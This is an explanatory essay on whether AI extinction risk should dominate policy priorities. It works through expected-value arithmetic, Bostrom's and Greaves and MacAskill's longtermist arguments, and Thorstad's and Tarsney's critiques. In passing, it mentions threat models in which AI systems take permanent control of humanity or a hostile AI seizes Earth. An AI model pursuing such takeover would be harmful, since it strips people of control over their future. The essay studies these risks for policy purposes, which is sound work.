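# Should one catastrophic risk dominate all other policy priorities?

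## What it means for one risk to dominate policy

Governments, charities and individuals can't work on every danger at once, so they have to decide which ones come first. They usually compare how many people each danger threatens, how likely it is, and how much a given effort would reduce it. Some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that one danger matters so much more by these measures that the rest hardly count. They say that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that a loss that large outweighs almost anything else the same money and effort could prevent. Others reject the argument, or accept it but draw a much more limited conclusion.

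*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper on the leading arguments for AI risk, argues that the weaker the case for a catastrophe from AI, the stronger the relative claim of poverty, global health and climate change to priority.

The best-known public statement on the subject treats extinction from AI as one priority among several. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling on the world to make preventing extinction from AI "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, including pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as the climate writer Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the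 United Nations. The signatories put AI in a group of dangers without ranking it within the group, or ranking the group against schools or hospitals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also makes no claim that AI should dominate. It describes extinction from AI as "one of the world's most important problems", and in it Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, calls for the same level of effort that countries have put into the risks of nuclear war. Some signatories may well hold a stronger view than the one they signed.

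By autumn 2026 the warnings had become blunter. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that leading AI scientists had backed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at Anthropic who saw a real risk of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon. A month later the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, argued that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, doing so is surely worthwhile, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

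Gowers is using expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. If *N* people are alive and an action lowers the probability of extinction by *d*, the action saves *d* × *N* lives in expectation. With about 8.2 billion people and *d* = 0.001, that is 8.2 million lives. This figure is an average, since the mathematicians' work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

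The calculation gives eight million only if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by one thousandth of itself would save about 820,000 people in expectation, a tenth as many. The starting level of risk doesn't affect the result, since a fall from 50% to 49.9% saves as many people as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Researchers' estimates of the risk differ widely, from the figure in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* to the roughly 50% that Geoffrey Irving (2026) gave in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, but they matter to this calculation only through what they imply about how far anyone can reduce the risk. How far anyone can reduce it is the "if" in Gowers's sentence, and he doesn't claim to know. He also doesn't compare the eight million with what the same people could achieve elsewhere,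 so he has given a reason to act, but not nearly enough reason to put everything else second.

### Existential and global catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. The usual definitions follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts these catastrophes into four classes. In the first, humanity dies out early. In the second, it survives but never reaches technological maturity, which for Bostrom means close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. In the third, it reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In the fourth, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

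Only one of the four kinds of existential catastrophe requires everyone to die. If a worldwide dictatorship used advanced technology to keep itself in power permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe even if the population grew. The same could be true if AI systems took permanent control and left people alive but powerless. Published estimates often combine this outcome with extinction in one number, so a figure for "existential risk from AI" is not always an estimate of the risk of extinction.

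A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, sets the threshold at 5 billion deaths. A nuclear war and the famine after it might pass that threshold, but the war would not count as existential if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation, even many millennia later. The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years and about a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. People who care mainly about those alive today will focus on the larger number, while people who care mainly about the long future will focus on the smaller one and may rank nuclear war well below AI.

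Not everyone uses the words this way. In the U.S. Code, "existential risk" covers only human extinction, so it would exclude the permanent dictatorship, while "global catastrophic risk" covers anything that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale, with no minimum number of deaths. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge a catastrophe by how history actually turns out or by the prospects at the time. If a collapse left humanity a one-in-a-hundred chance of recovery and humanity then recovered, the collapse would count as an existential catastrophe only if judged by the prospects.

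### Three senses of dominance

"AI risk should dominate policy" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them. The weakest claim is **marginal priority**, which says that the next unit of money or effort would do the most good if spent on this risk. **Budget dominance** says that most available resources should go to this risk. The strongest claim, **overriding priority**, says that any reduction in the risk, however small, outweighs any other good.

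A made-up example shows how far apart they are. A small country spends $100 million a year on saving lives anywhere in the world, in ten blocks of $10 million. Each block can fund either vaccination or AI safety research. Every vaccination block saves 1,000 lives, while each research block achieves half as much as the one before because the best projects are funded first. The table shows how many lives each successive block is expected to save, under a modest and a generous assumption about the research.

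| Block | Vaccination | AI safety, modest case | AI safety, generous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| 3rd | 1,000 | 750 | 25,000 |
| 7th | 1,000 | 47 | 1,563 |
| 8th | 1,000 | 23 | 781 |
| 10th | 1,000 | 6 | 195 |

In the modest case, AI safety is the marginal priority at the start, because the first $10 million does three times as much good there as in vaccination. The second $10 million also does more good in AI safety, but the third does more in vaccination. The country therefore does best by giving AI safety, the most urgent cause, $20 million of its $100 million budget and vaccination the other $80 million.

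In the generous case, AI safety gets seven of the ten blocks, which is budget dominance. It doesn't have overriding priority, because the last three blocks go to vaccination. Once the country has funded the first seven blocks, AI safety is no longer the marginal priority, because whether a cause should get the next dollar depends on how much it already has.

Giving AI safety overriding priority would mean spending all ten blocks on it even in the modest case, where the tenth block saves six people in expectation and results in a thousand other deaths. Money for pensions and parks would also have to go to AI safety, as long as it reduced the risk at all. Nothing in the table could justify that, so a defender has to add a premise, normally that extinction destroys far more than the lives of the people now living.

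Bostrom comes close to the overriding claim when he writes that one might argue that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" has a greater expected value than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives for certain. But he offers maxipok, his rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, only as a rule of thumb. He says there are other moral ends, and he limits the rule to actions that people take out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. Governments do much of their work, such as paying pensions and keeping treaties, for other reasons.

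### Who is deciding

The right choice can depend on who is making it, even when the facts are the same, mainly because decision-makers differ in how much they control and whose resources they use.

A person choosing a career has one working life and contributes a tiny part of the world's effort, so their choice hardly changes where extra work would do the most good. Marginal priority is therefore enough by itself to justify devoting a whole career to one risk. In 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers, Tsimerman was very worried about extinction, but he also no longer saw much future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. This second reason is personal, and it meant he had less to give up by moving. A mathematician who still loved the work, or a good malaria researcher,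 could share all of Tsimerman's beliefs about AI and reasonably stay in their field.

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that helps people find careers that do good. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains why its staff would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. They think that most of the very best career options now lie there. They also say that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI, and that their shift would make the fields they were leaving more neglected. They saw room for somebody else to start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It is consistent for 80,000 Hours to give nearly all its new effort to AI without wanting the whole world to do the same.

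Whether a philanthropist should focus on one risk depends on how much they have to give. A donor with $1,000 can fund a small part of the best opportunity, while a foundation with billions uses up the best opportunities and has to move on to less valuable ones. *Worldview Diversification*, by Coefficient Giving, one of the largest American grantmakers, suggests that smaller donors may sensibly focus on a single area. Coefficient Giving divides its own money among global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animal welfare, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because it doubts that anyone can compare such different kinds of good on one scale. It accepts that it should put everything into one approach if that approach were overwhelmingly better, but says it does not think it is in that position.

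A government controls far more than either, and it can use law as well as money. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself expects an international treaty slowing AI development to do more for safety than any mathematics, at least in the short term. But a government spends its citizens' money and needs their consent. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democracy could adopt and keep a policy founded on the overwhelming importance of future generations, because a government that tried would lose most of its voters. They say the policy would mean higher taxes and cuts to Social Security, medical care and the arts, which do little to reduce existential risk. It might also mean regulation so cautious that people alive today miss out on cures.

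That argument is about what a state is able to do, and partly about what it is justified in doing to its citizens. It leaves open whether extinction is the worst thing that could happen. An individual might be right to devote a career to a cause even if a government would be wrong to spend its whole budget on it.

Polls are only a limited guide to what voters would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 survey in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the wording of the Center for AI Safety statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. Both groups were responding to wording that placed AI risk "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war and mentioned no trade-offs. A voter could agree with that wording and still refuse to give up a hospital to reduce AI risk.

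### The arguments in outline

Two arguments support letting one risk dominate policy. The argument from future people is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives, so even slightly reducing the risk is worth more than very large benefits today. This can support giving the risk priority over everything else. The argument from present people is that a catastrophe could kill billions of people alive now, who have reason to pay a good deal to avoid it. This argument leaves out future lives and is easier to accept, but how much priority it supports depends on costs and on what else the money could buy.

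There are several objections to letting one risk dominate policy. Returns may diminish as spending grows. Other catastrophes may have as good a claim to priority. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, records five speakers who would deal with threats such as climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens first because they find them more credible. It also records the complaint that putting any probability on AI doom is mere speculation. Other objections are that tiny probabilities of vast stakes should not decide everything, that people disagree about what matters morally, and that it is valuable to keep options open until people know more. These objections do not all count against the same claim. Diminishing returns can rule out budget dominance without ruling out marginal priority, whereas someone who rejects the probabilities altogether has no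 reason yet to give AI even the next dollar.

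## The argument from the size of the future

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) came to the argument from future people by asking how much humanity loses if it settles space late. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). If each star could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If people could also live as simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

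Bostrom concluded from numbers like these that for utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. The numbers also seem to be a reason to pursue the fastest possible technological progress, but he argued that reducing risk matters more. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or slow down the settlement of space by decades at most. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

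Bostrom did not reach the same conclusion for people who think they owe nothing to those who might never exist. On that view, the main loss from extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. He put that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and called it "very important but not completely dominating". He added that the stakes rise if some people now alive could live to enjoy a settled universe, but those people would also have a reason to want it settled sooner.

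Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, which he restated in 2013, gives similar advice to anyone pursuing the impartial good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects it mainly because it treats all outcomes that avoid existential catastrophe alike. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that the general path along which humanity's descendants develop matters most in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, made the argument more precise and tried to show that non-utilitarians should accept it too. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions.

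### The premises

Applied to extinction, the argument has five premises:

1. Future people count equally. A good life is worth as much whenever it happens, and it is better that such lives happen than that they don't.
2. There may be vastly many future people.
3. Some actions available now change the probability that those people will exist.
4. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.
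5. No near-term good compares with the expected value of the future lives at stake.

If all five are true, the best use of resources is to reduce the risk of extinction.

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) defends giving future interests equal weight by imagining a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. Most people would save the two. The example is a good reason to think that lateness alone doesn't matter. But it involves people who will exist whatever happens, so it doesn't support the more controversial claim that the world is worse if happy people never come into existence.

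Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument fails if benefits count for even modestly less the later they come. Suppose that ten billion people are born every century forever, and that each life counts for 1% less for every year it lies in the future. All future lives then add up to only about ten billion, slightly more than today's population. Greaves and MacAskill report that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, but cite a survey in which only 38% of economists who specialise in discounting did so.

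The argument assumes that people can change the probability of a long future, which requires their actions to have lasting effects. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is such a hole, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is a shallower hole, because people who escape one catastrophe may die in the next, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on how likely that is.

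### What the benefit ratio proves

Greaves and MacAskill argue that when a society or a person is deciding how to spend money that could go to any cause, or a person is choosing a career, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future starts about a hundred years from now. They don't say that it settles every decision.

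They derive this from a condition they call the benefit ratio. Let *F* be the largest expected far-future benefit that someone could achieve without net harm in the near future, and let *B* be the largest expected near-future benefit. The condition is that *F* is many times *B*.

Suppose *F* is at least ten times *B*, and take any option whose total value is within 10% of the best. Since an option worth *F* is available, this one must be worth at least 0.9*F*. At most *B*, which is no more than 0.1*F*, can come from the near future, so at least 0.8*F* must come from the far future. That is at least eight times the option's near-future benefit. It is also at least 80% of the greatest far-future benefit available, as long as the choice excludes options that do net harm in the near future. "Harm" here means leaving people worse off than if the money had been wasted, so moving money from malaria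 to AI doesn't count.

The proof is sound, so the dispute is over whether the ratio is large. But the proof concerns benefits, and a large share of the benefits may not require a large share of the money. In the generous case of the earlier example, a small country divides $100 million between vaccination and AI safety research with steeply diminishing returns. If the lives saved by research count as future lives, the benefit ratio is 20, because spending everything on research would save about 200,000 lives and spending everything on vaccination would save 10,000. Yet if the country gave research only $30 million, it would still save just over 90% as many lives as the best possible split would. Strong longtermism would be true of this country even if it spent 70% of the money on vaccination.

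### How many future people there could be

Greaves and MacAskill took their population figures from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). "Digital life" means conscious minds that run on computers. Such minds could live in more places than human bodies can, and could get more life from the same amount of energy.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
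|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The first row assumes that humanity lasts about a million years, similar to other mammal species, with a population close to the 11 billion the United Nations projects for 2100. For the Solar System, Newberry multiplied the Earth's population by two billion, because the Sun emits about two billion times the power that reaches the Earth.

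The expected number of future people is the sum of these totals, each weighted by one's credence in that scenario (how likely one thinks it is). The totals are so far apart that the largest scenario with any real credence accounts for almost all of the sum. A credence of 0.01% in a biological civilisation across the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives, whatever one thinks about the smaller scenarios. Pessimism has much less effect, since a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the sum.

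Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, while Newberry arrives at about 10³⁰. But nobody has the evidence to choose between a 0.01% and a 0.0001% credence in galactic settlement, and that choice changes the total a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge this problem and repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ lives. The 10¹⁴ figure is the fairest test of the argument because it excludes space settlement and digital minds, and it is still about 12,000 times the number of people alive today.

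### What the money buys

Greaves and MacAskill take the best near-term use of money to be insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume that this rate holds however much anyone spends, which favors bednets in the comparison. The next table gives their estimates of how many future lives $100 would save in expectation, for each size of future.

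| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Pandemic preparation, asteroid detection and the AI programme all beat bednets in the first two columns. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, pandemic preparation falls slightly short of bednets and asteroid detection falls far short, so only the AI programme still supports strong longtermism.

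AI is also the risk with the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. They start from expert estimates of a 1–10% chance of existential catastrophe and, to be cautious, assume at least 0.1% over the next century. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Together, these figures imply that the spending would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.

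Greaves and MacAskill also give a combination of numbers with which the argument fails. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the risk from AI is only 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, far fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They call this combination unreasonable, though they admit the point is contentious. Researchers' more recent estimates make a 0.001% risk from AI very hard to defend, but how much of the risk $1 billion would remove is still a guess.

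Estimates of the cost of saving a future life depend on guesses even for asteroids, which scientists can count. Using an older estimate for a $20 billion deflection system, Greaves and colleagues put the cost at $400 per life, assuming 10¹⁴ future lives. On the same assumption, Greaves and MacAskill's figure for asteroid detection works out at more than $3 million per life. The projects differ, but most of the gap comes from the assumed chance that an asteroid causes extinction within a century, which is one in a million in the first calculation and one in 15 billion in the second.

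### A $10 billion choice

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion to spend on either bednets or AI safety. At $4,000 a life, bednets would save 2.5 million people. If the foundation counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the AI programme would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation.

Now suppose that the foundation counts future people too, and expects 10¹⁶ of them. It could reach this number without believing in a galactic civilisation if it were 99% confident that ten billion people will live in each century for a million years, and gave a 1% chance to a trillion per century for 100 million years. The AI programme then breaks even at a reduction of 2.5 in 10 billion, which is more than a million times smaller than before.

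The cautious estimate from Greaves and MacAskill falls between these two thresholds. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points and the effect grows in proportion, $10 billion lowers it by 0.01 points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves 820,000 living people in expectation, a third as many as the bednets would save. Including 10¹⁶ future lives raises the expected number saved to a trillion, 400,000 times as many as the bednets. On these figures, the AI programme saves more lives than the bednets only if future people count. Someone who thinks $10 billion could lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would choose the AI programme even without counting them.

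### Which kind of dominance follows

If every premise holds, extinction risk is the marginal priority for anyone who is free to spend on any cause.

Budget dominance follows only if spending on extinction risk remains far better than spending on near-term goods even after it has grown very large. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. Still, in the $10 billion example, returns would have to fall 400,000-fold before bednets matched them. Someone who wanted only to maximize expected value would keep funding work on extinction risk until hardly anything useful remained to fund. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, well short of budget dominance.

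The size of the future doesn't give extinction risk overriding priority, because any finite number of future lives sets an exchange rate between reducing that risk and other goods. With 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk by one in 10²⁰ is worth a ten-thousandth of a life, so saving one person from malaria would be better. If the number of future lives is large enough, though, this limit hardly matters in practice. With 10²⁴ future lives, lowering the risk by one in 100 trillion is worth more than saving everyone now alive.

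The premises also rank options by how good they are, without establishing what anyone has a duty to do. Greaves and colleagues point out that you needn't ruin your clothes to fetch a child's football from a pond, but you must to save the child from drowning. They say people are morally required to take an option that is far better than the others if the extra personal sacrifice is small. Greaves and MacAskill allow that there may be a limit to how much a society is morally required to sacrifice, but they think present societies are nowhere near it. That supports spending much more on the far future than anyone does now, but not spending everything on it.

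### The contested premises

All five premises have critics:

- **Equal weight.** Some philosophers deny that it is good to add happy people to the world, and others expect future lives to be bad on balance.
- **A vast future.** The expected number of future people is far smaller if humanity will keep facing serious risks after this one.
- **Power to change the odds.** Critics doubt that anyone can foresee how an action will affect the very distant future.
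- **Expected value.** Many people refuse to let a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweigh a certain good.
- **No comparable near-term good.** Some economists argue that other ways of saving lives also have enormous long-run effects.

Greaves and MacAskill think their case is weakest in its cost-effectiveness figures, its handling of how little anyone knows about the far future, and its use of expected value when probabilities are tiny.

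The economists' objection is the least obvious, because bednets look so much less cost-effective than work on AI risk. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept that future people count equally and that there may be vastly many of them. But they question the usual assumption that the descendants of a catastrophe's survivors eventually bring the population back to where it would have been, so that only extinction deprives humanity of its future. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all buildings and machines, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages would therefore stay the same, and in standard economic models so would the number of children per family. The population could still grow, but it would always be half as large as it would have been without the war. Preventing the war would then be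 worth half as much as preventing extinction, rather than a minute fraction.

The same reasoning makes saving a life today far more valuable. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a programme that saves people with bednets and also gives them enough capital to keep average capital per person unchanged, which costs about $45,000 per life saved. The population would then be permanently larger, by the same proportion as it is today. With 10²⁴ future lives, each $100 would add 275 billion lives, over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics and about a quarter of their figure for AI. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the number literally.

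They are right to, because the calculation fits poorly with the way researchers arrive at totals like 10²⁴. Newberry assumes that humanity eventually grows to the limit that resources allow in each place it settles. Under that assumption, a population grows back after a disaster, and an extra family today doesn't mean proportionally more people in the distant future. But in that case, as Alexandrie and Eden point out, preventing the permanent loss of farmland would raise the population for as long as humanity lasts, so it too could compete with preventing extinction as a priority.

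## Later dangers, and ways to improve the future other than survival

The argument from the size of the future counts everyone who might live if humanity avoids extinction this century, but those people will face dangers of their own. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that future people count equally and that the option with the highest expected value is best. He argues that preventing extinction now may still do only modest good, because humanity may well die out in the next century instead. MacAskill and Guive Assadi object for a different reason. They think people can improve the far future in ways other than preventing extinction.

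### When the danger keeps coming back

Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − *r*, through two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

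The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now take an action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and has no effect on later risks. It raises the chance of getting through this century by *fr*. Getting through is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the rest, which adds up to *v*/*r*. So the action is worth

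*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Cutting this century's risk by one tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries. That gain is worth two percent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. Removing this century's risk altogether would add only one century's worth of value.

Since *r* cancels out, halving a 20% risk is worth no more than halving a 2% risk. Comparing equal cuts in percentage points makes a high risk look even worse as a target: a cut of 0.1 points adds half a century's value if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only a two-hundredth of a century's value if it is 20%. People who warn that extinction is likely are therefore weakening the long-term case for preventing it, unless they also think that the risk will fall later. (A high risk may be easier to reduce, which would offset some of this.)

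Even a tenth of a century of human life is worth a lot. In the earlier example, a foundation with $10 billion could save 2.5 million people with bednets, or fund an AI safety programme that lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20%, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives, including those of people now alive. The AI programme then saves five million lives in expectation, twice as many as the bednets. When the foundation expected 10¹⁶ future people, the programme saved 400,000 times as many as the bednets. On Thorstad's model, AI safety could still be the marginal priority, but it would stop being so once its returns fell by half, so the case for budget dominance is very weak.

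Thorstad looks for changes to the model that might restore the larger figure. If the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, the cut from 20% to 18% adds half of *v*. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, the cut adds about 60*v*, but only if the expansion begins almost at once. If every century is instead worth *v*, an action that lowered the risk by a tenth in every future century would add just over half of *v*.

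### Recalculating earlier estimates

Some well-known estimates of the value of reducing existential risk change greatly once they include later dangers. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives, and multiplied that number by the reduction in risk. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about two in a million in each of the ten million centuries. People today have some influence over the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but hardly any after that.

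Thorstad also reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts biological risk by 1%. On the most favourable of their three models, the programme would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. That assumes humanity otherwise lasts a million years. If total existential risk is instead 20% per century, as Thorstad assumes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

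Thorstad's third correction concerns population. Totals such as 10¹⁴ are based on how many people a place could support, but birth rates are falling in countries that could easily support more people. He cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which families settle at an average of 1.66 children and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 30 billion future people, the foundation's AI programme would save about 3.8 million lives, still slightly more than the bednets would. But a few decades of data are weak evidence for two thousand years of steady decline, and Thorstad himself notes that digital minds might multiply far more readily than humans.

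### A time of perils

The large numbers return if the risk is high now and will soon be very low. This is the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Let the risk be *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and much lower afterwards, and let *S* be the value of a future that starts at the lower risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

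*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *S*.

The first part is the benefit during the perilous centuries and is never more than *fv*. The second part is the added chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, *S* is worth about 10,000 centuries. If safety begins next century, the cut from 20% to 18% raises the chance of reaching it by two percentage points, which is worth 200 centuries. That is 2,000 times the value of the same cut when the risk never falls.

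The next table applies the formula to other cases. Each figure is the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

The value falls quickly from left to right because a long run of dangerous centuries leaves little chance of reaching the safe ones. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The person facing the weekend should do everything possible to survive until Monday, but the person facing the year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

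Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own technology. Thorstad finds this too vague to justify expecting such a large fall in risk. He uses the example of countries uniting. India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people, so a joint government of all countries would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either has now. That would give it more reason to invest in safety, but not nearly enough to reduce risk that much.

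Leopold Aschenbrenner made a better-developed argument in 2020 by adapting an economic model of growth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a rising share of their income on safety. Under some conditions, this drives the risk towards zero. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, as it does with climate change, whereas the dangers that most worry people like Ord come from new technology. Safety research can create such technology too. For example, a system that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also describes what a society should spend, but countries may spend far less when most of the benefit goes to others.

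Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, out of a total existential risk of one in six. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

The remaining argument is that AI could end the time of perils. Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. If so, the time of perils might end once people had safely built such a system, and work on AI safety would be worth close to the highest figures in the table. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but doesn't answer it, because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. This is a serious gap, since many of the people he is arguing with expect AI to transform the world this century. But those people need a very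 strong version of the argument. A later risk of 0.01% is no higher than Ord's estimate for natural disasters alone, so AI would have to remove practically all human-made danger, including the danger from AI, and keep doing so for thousands of centuries.

This possibility matters even if we aren't confident in it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance of reducing later risk to almost nothing. The arithmetic supports this. If there is a 1% chance that risk falls to 0.01% per century after a single perilous century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, then cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 2.1 centuries. That is around 20 times as much as if risk were certain to stay at 20%, and the foundation's AI programme saves about 40 times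 as many people as the bednets. The safer scenario makes up most of the value unless its probability is below about 1 in 2,000.

Thorstad rejects this way of arguing in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He considers the time of perils implausible and thinks nobody has offered enough evidence to overcome that. He is right that a 1% chance needs defending, but so does a chance below 1 in 2,000, which is hard to defend while nobody has answered the argument from AI. Thorstad's model enormously reduces the advantage of preventing extinction but doesn't eliminate it, and the remaining advantage depends mostly on how likely a lasting safe period is.

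### How effects fade

A later catastrophe is one of several events that could end the benefit of an action. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives a more general model, in which the benefit lasts until some event makes it irrelevant. If people today prevent extinction, a later extinction would end the benefit. The benefit would also end at the point when another intelligent species would have replaced humanity. If that species would have evolved a few million years after humanity died out, preventing extinction would gain only the years in between.

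Let *p* be the increase in the chance that civilisation exists a thousand years from now, *V*(*t*) its value per year at a time *t* after that, and *r* the yearly rate of cancelling events. The expected benefit is

*p* × ∫ *V*(*t*) *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*.

The factor *e*^(−*rt*) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the benefit by time *t*. It reduces the expected value of later benefits as a discount rate would, although Tarsney gives full weight to future people.

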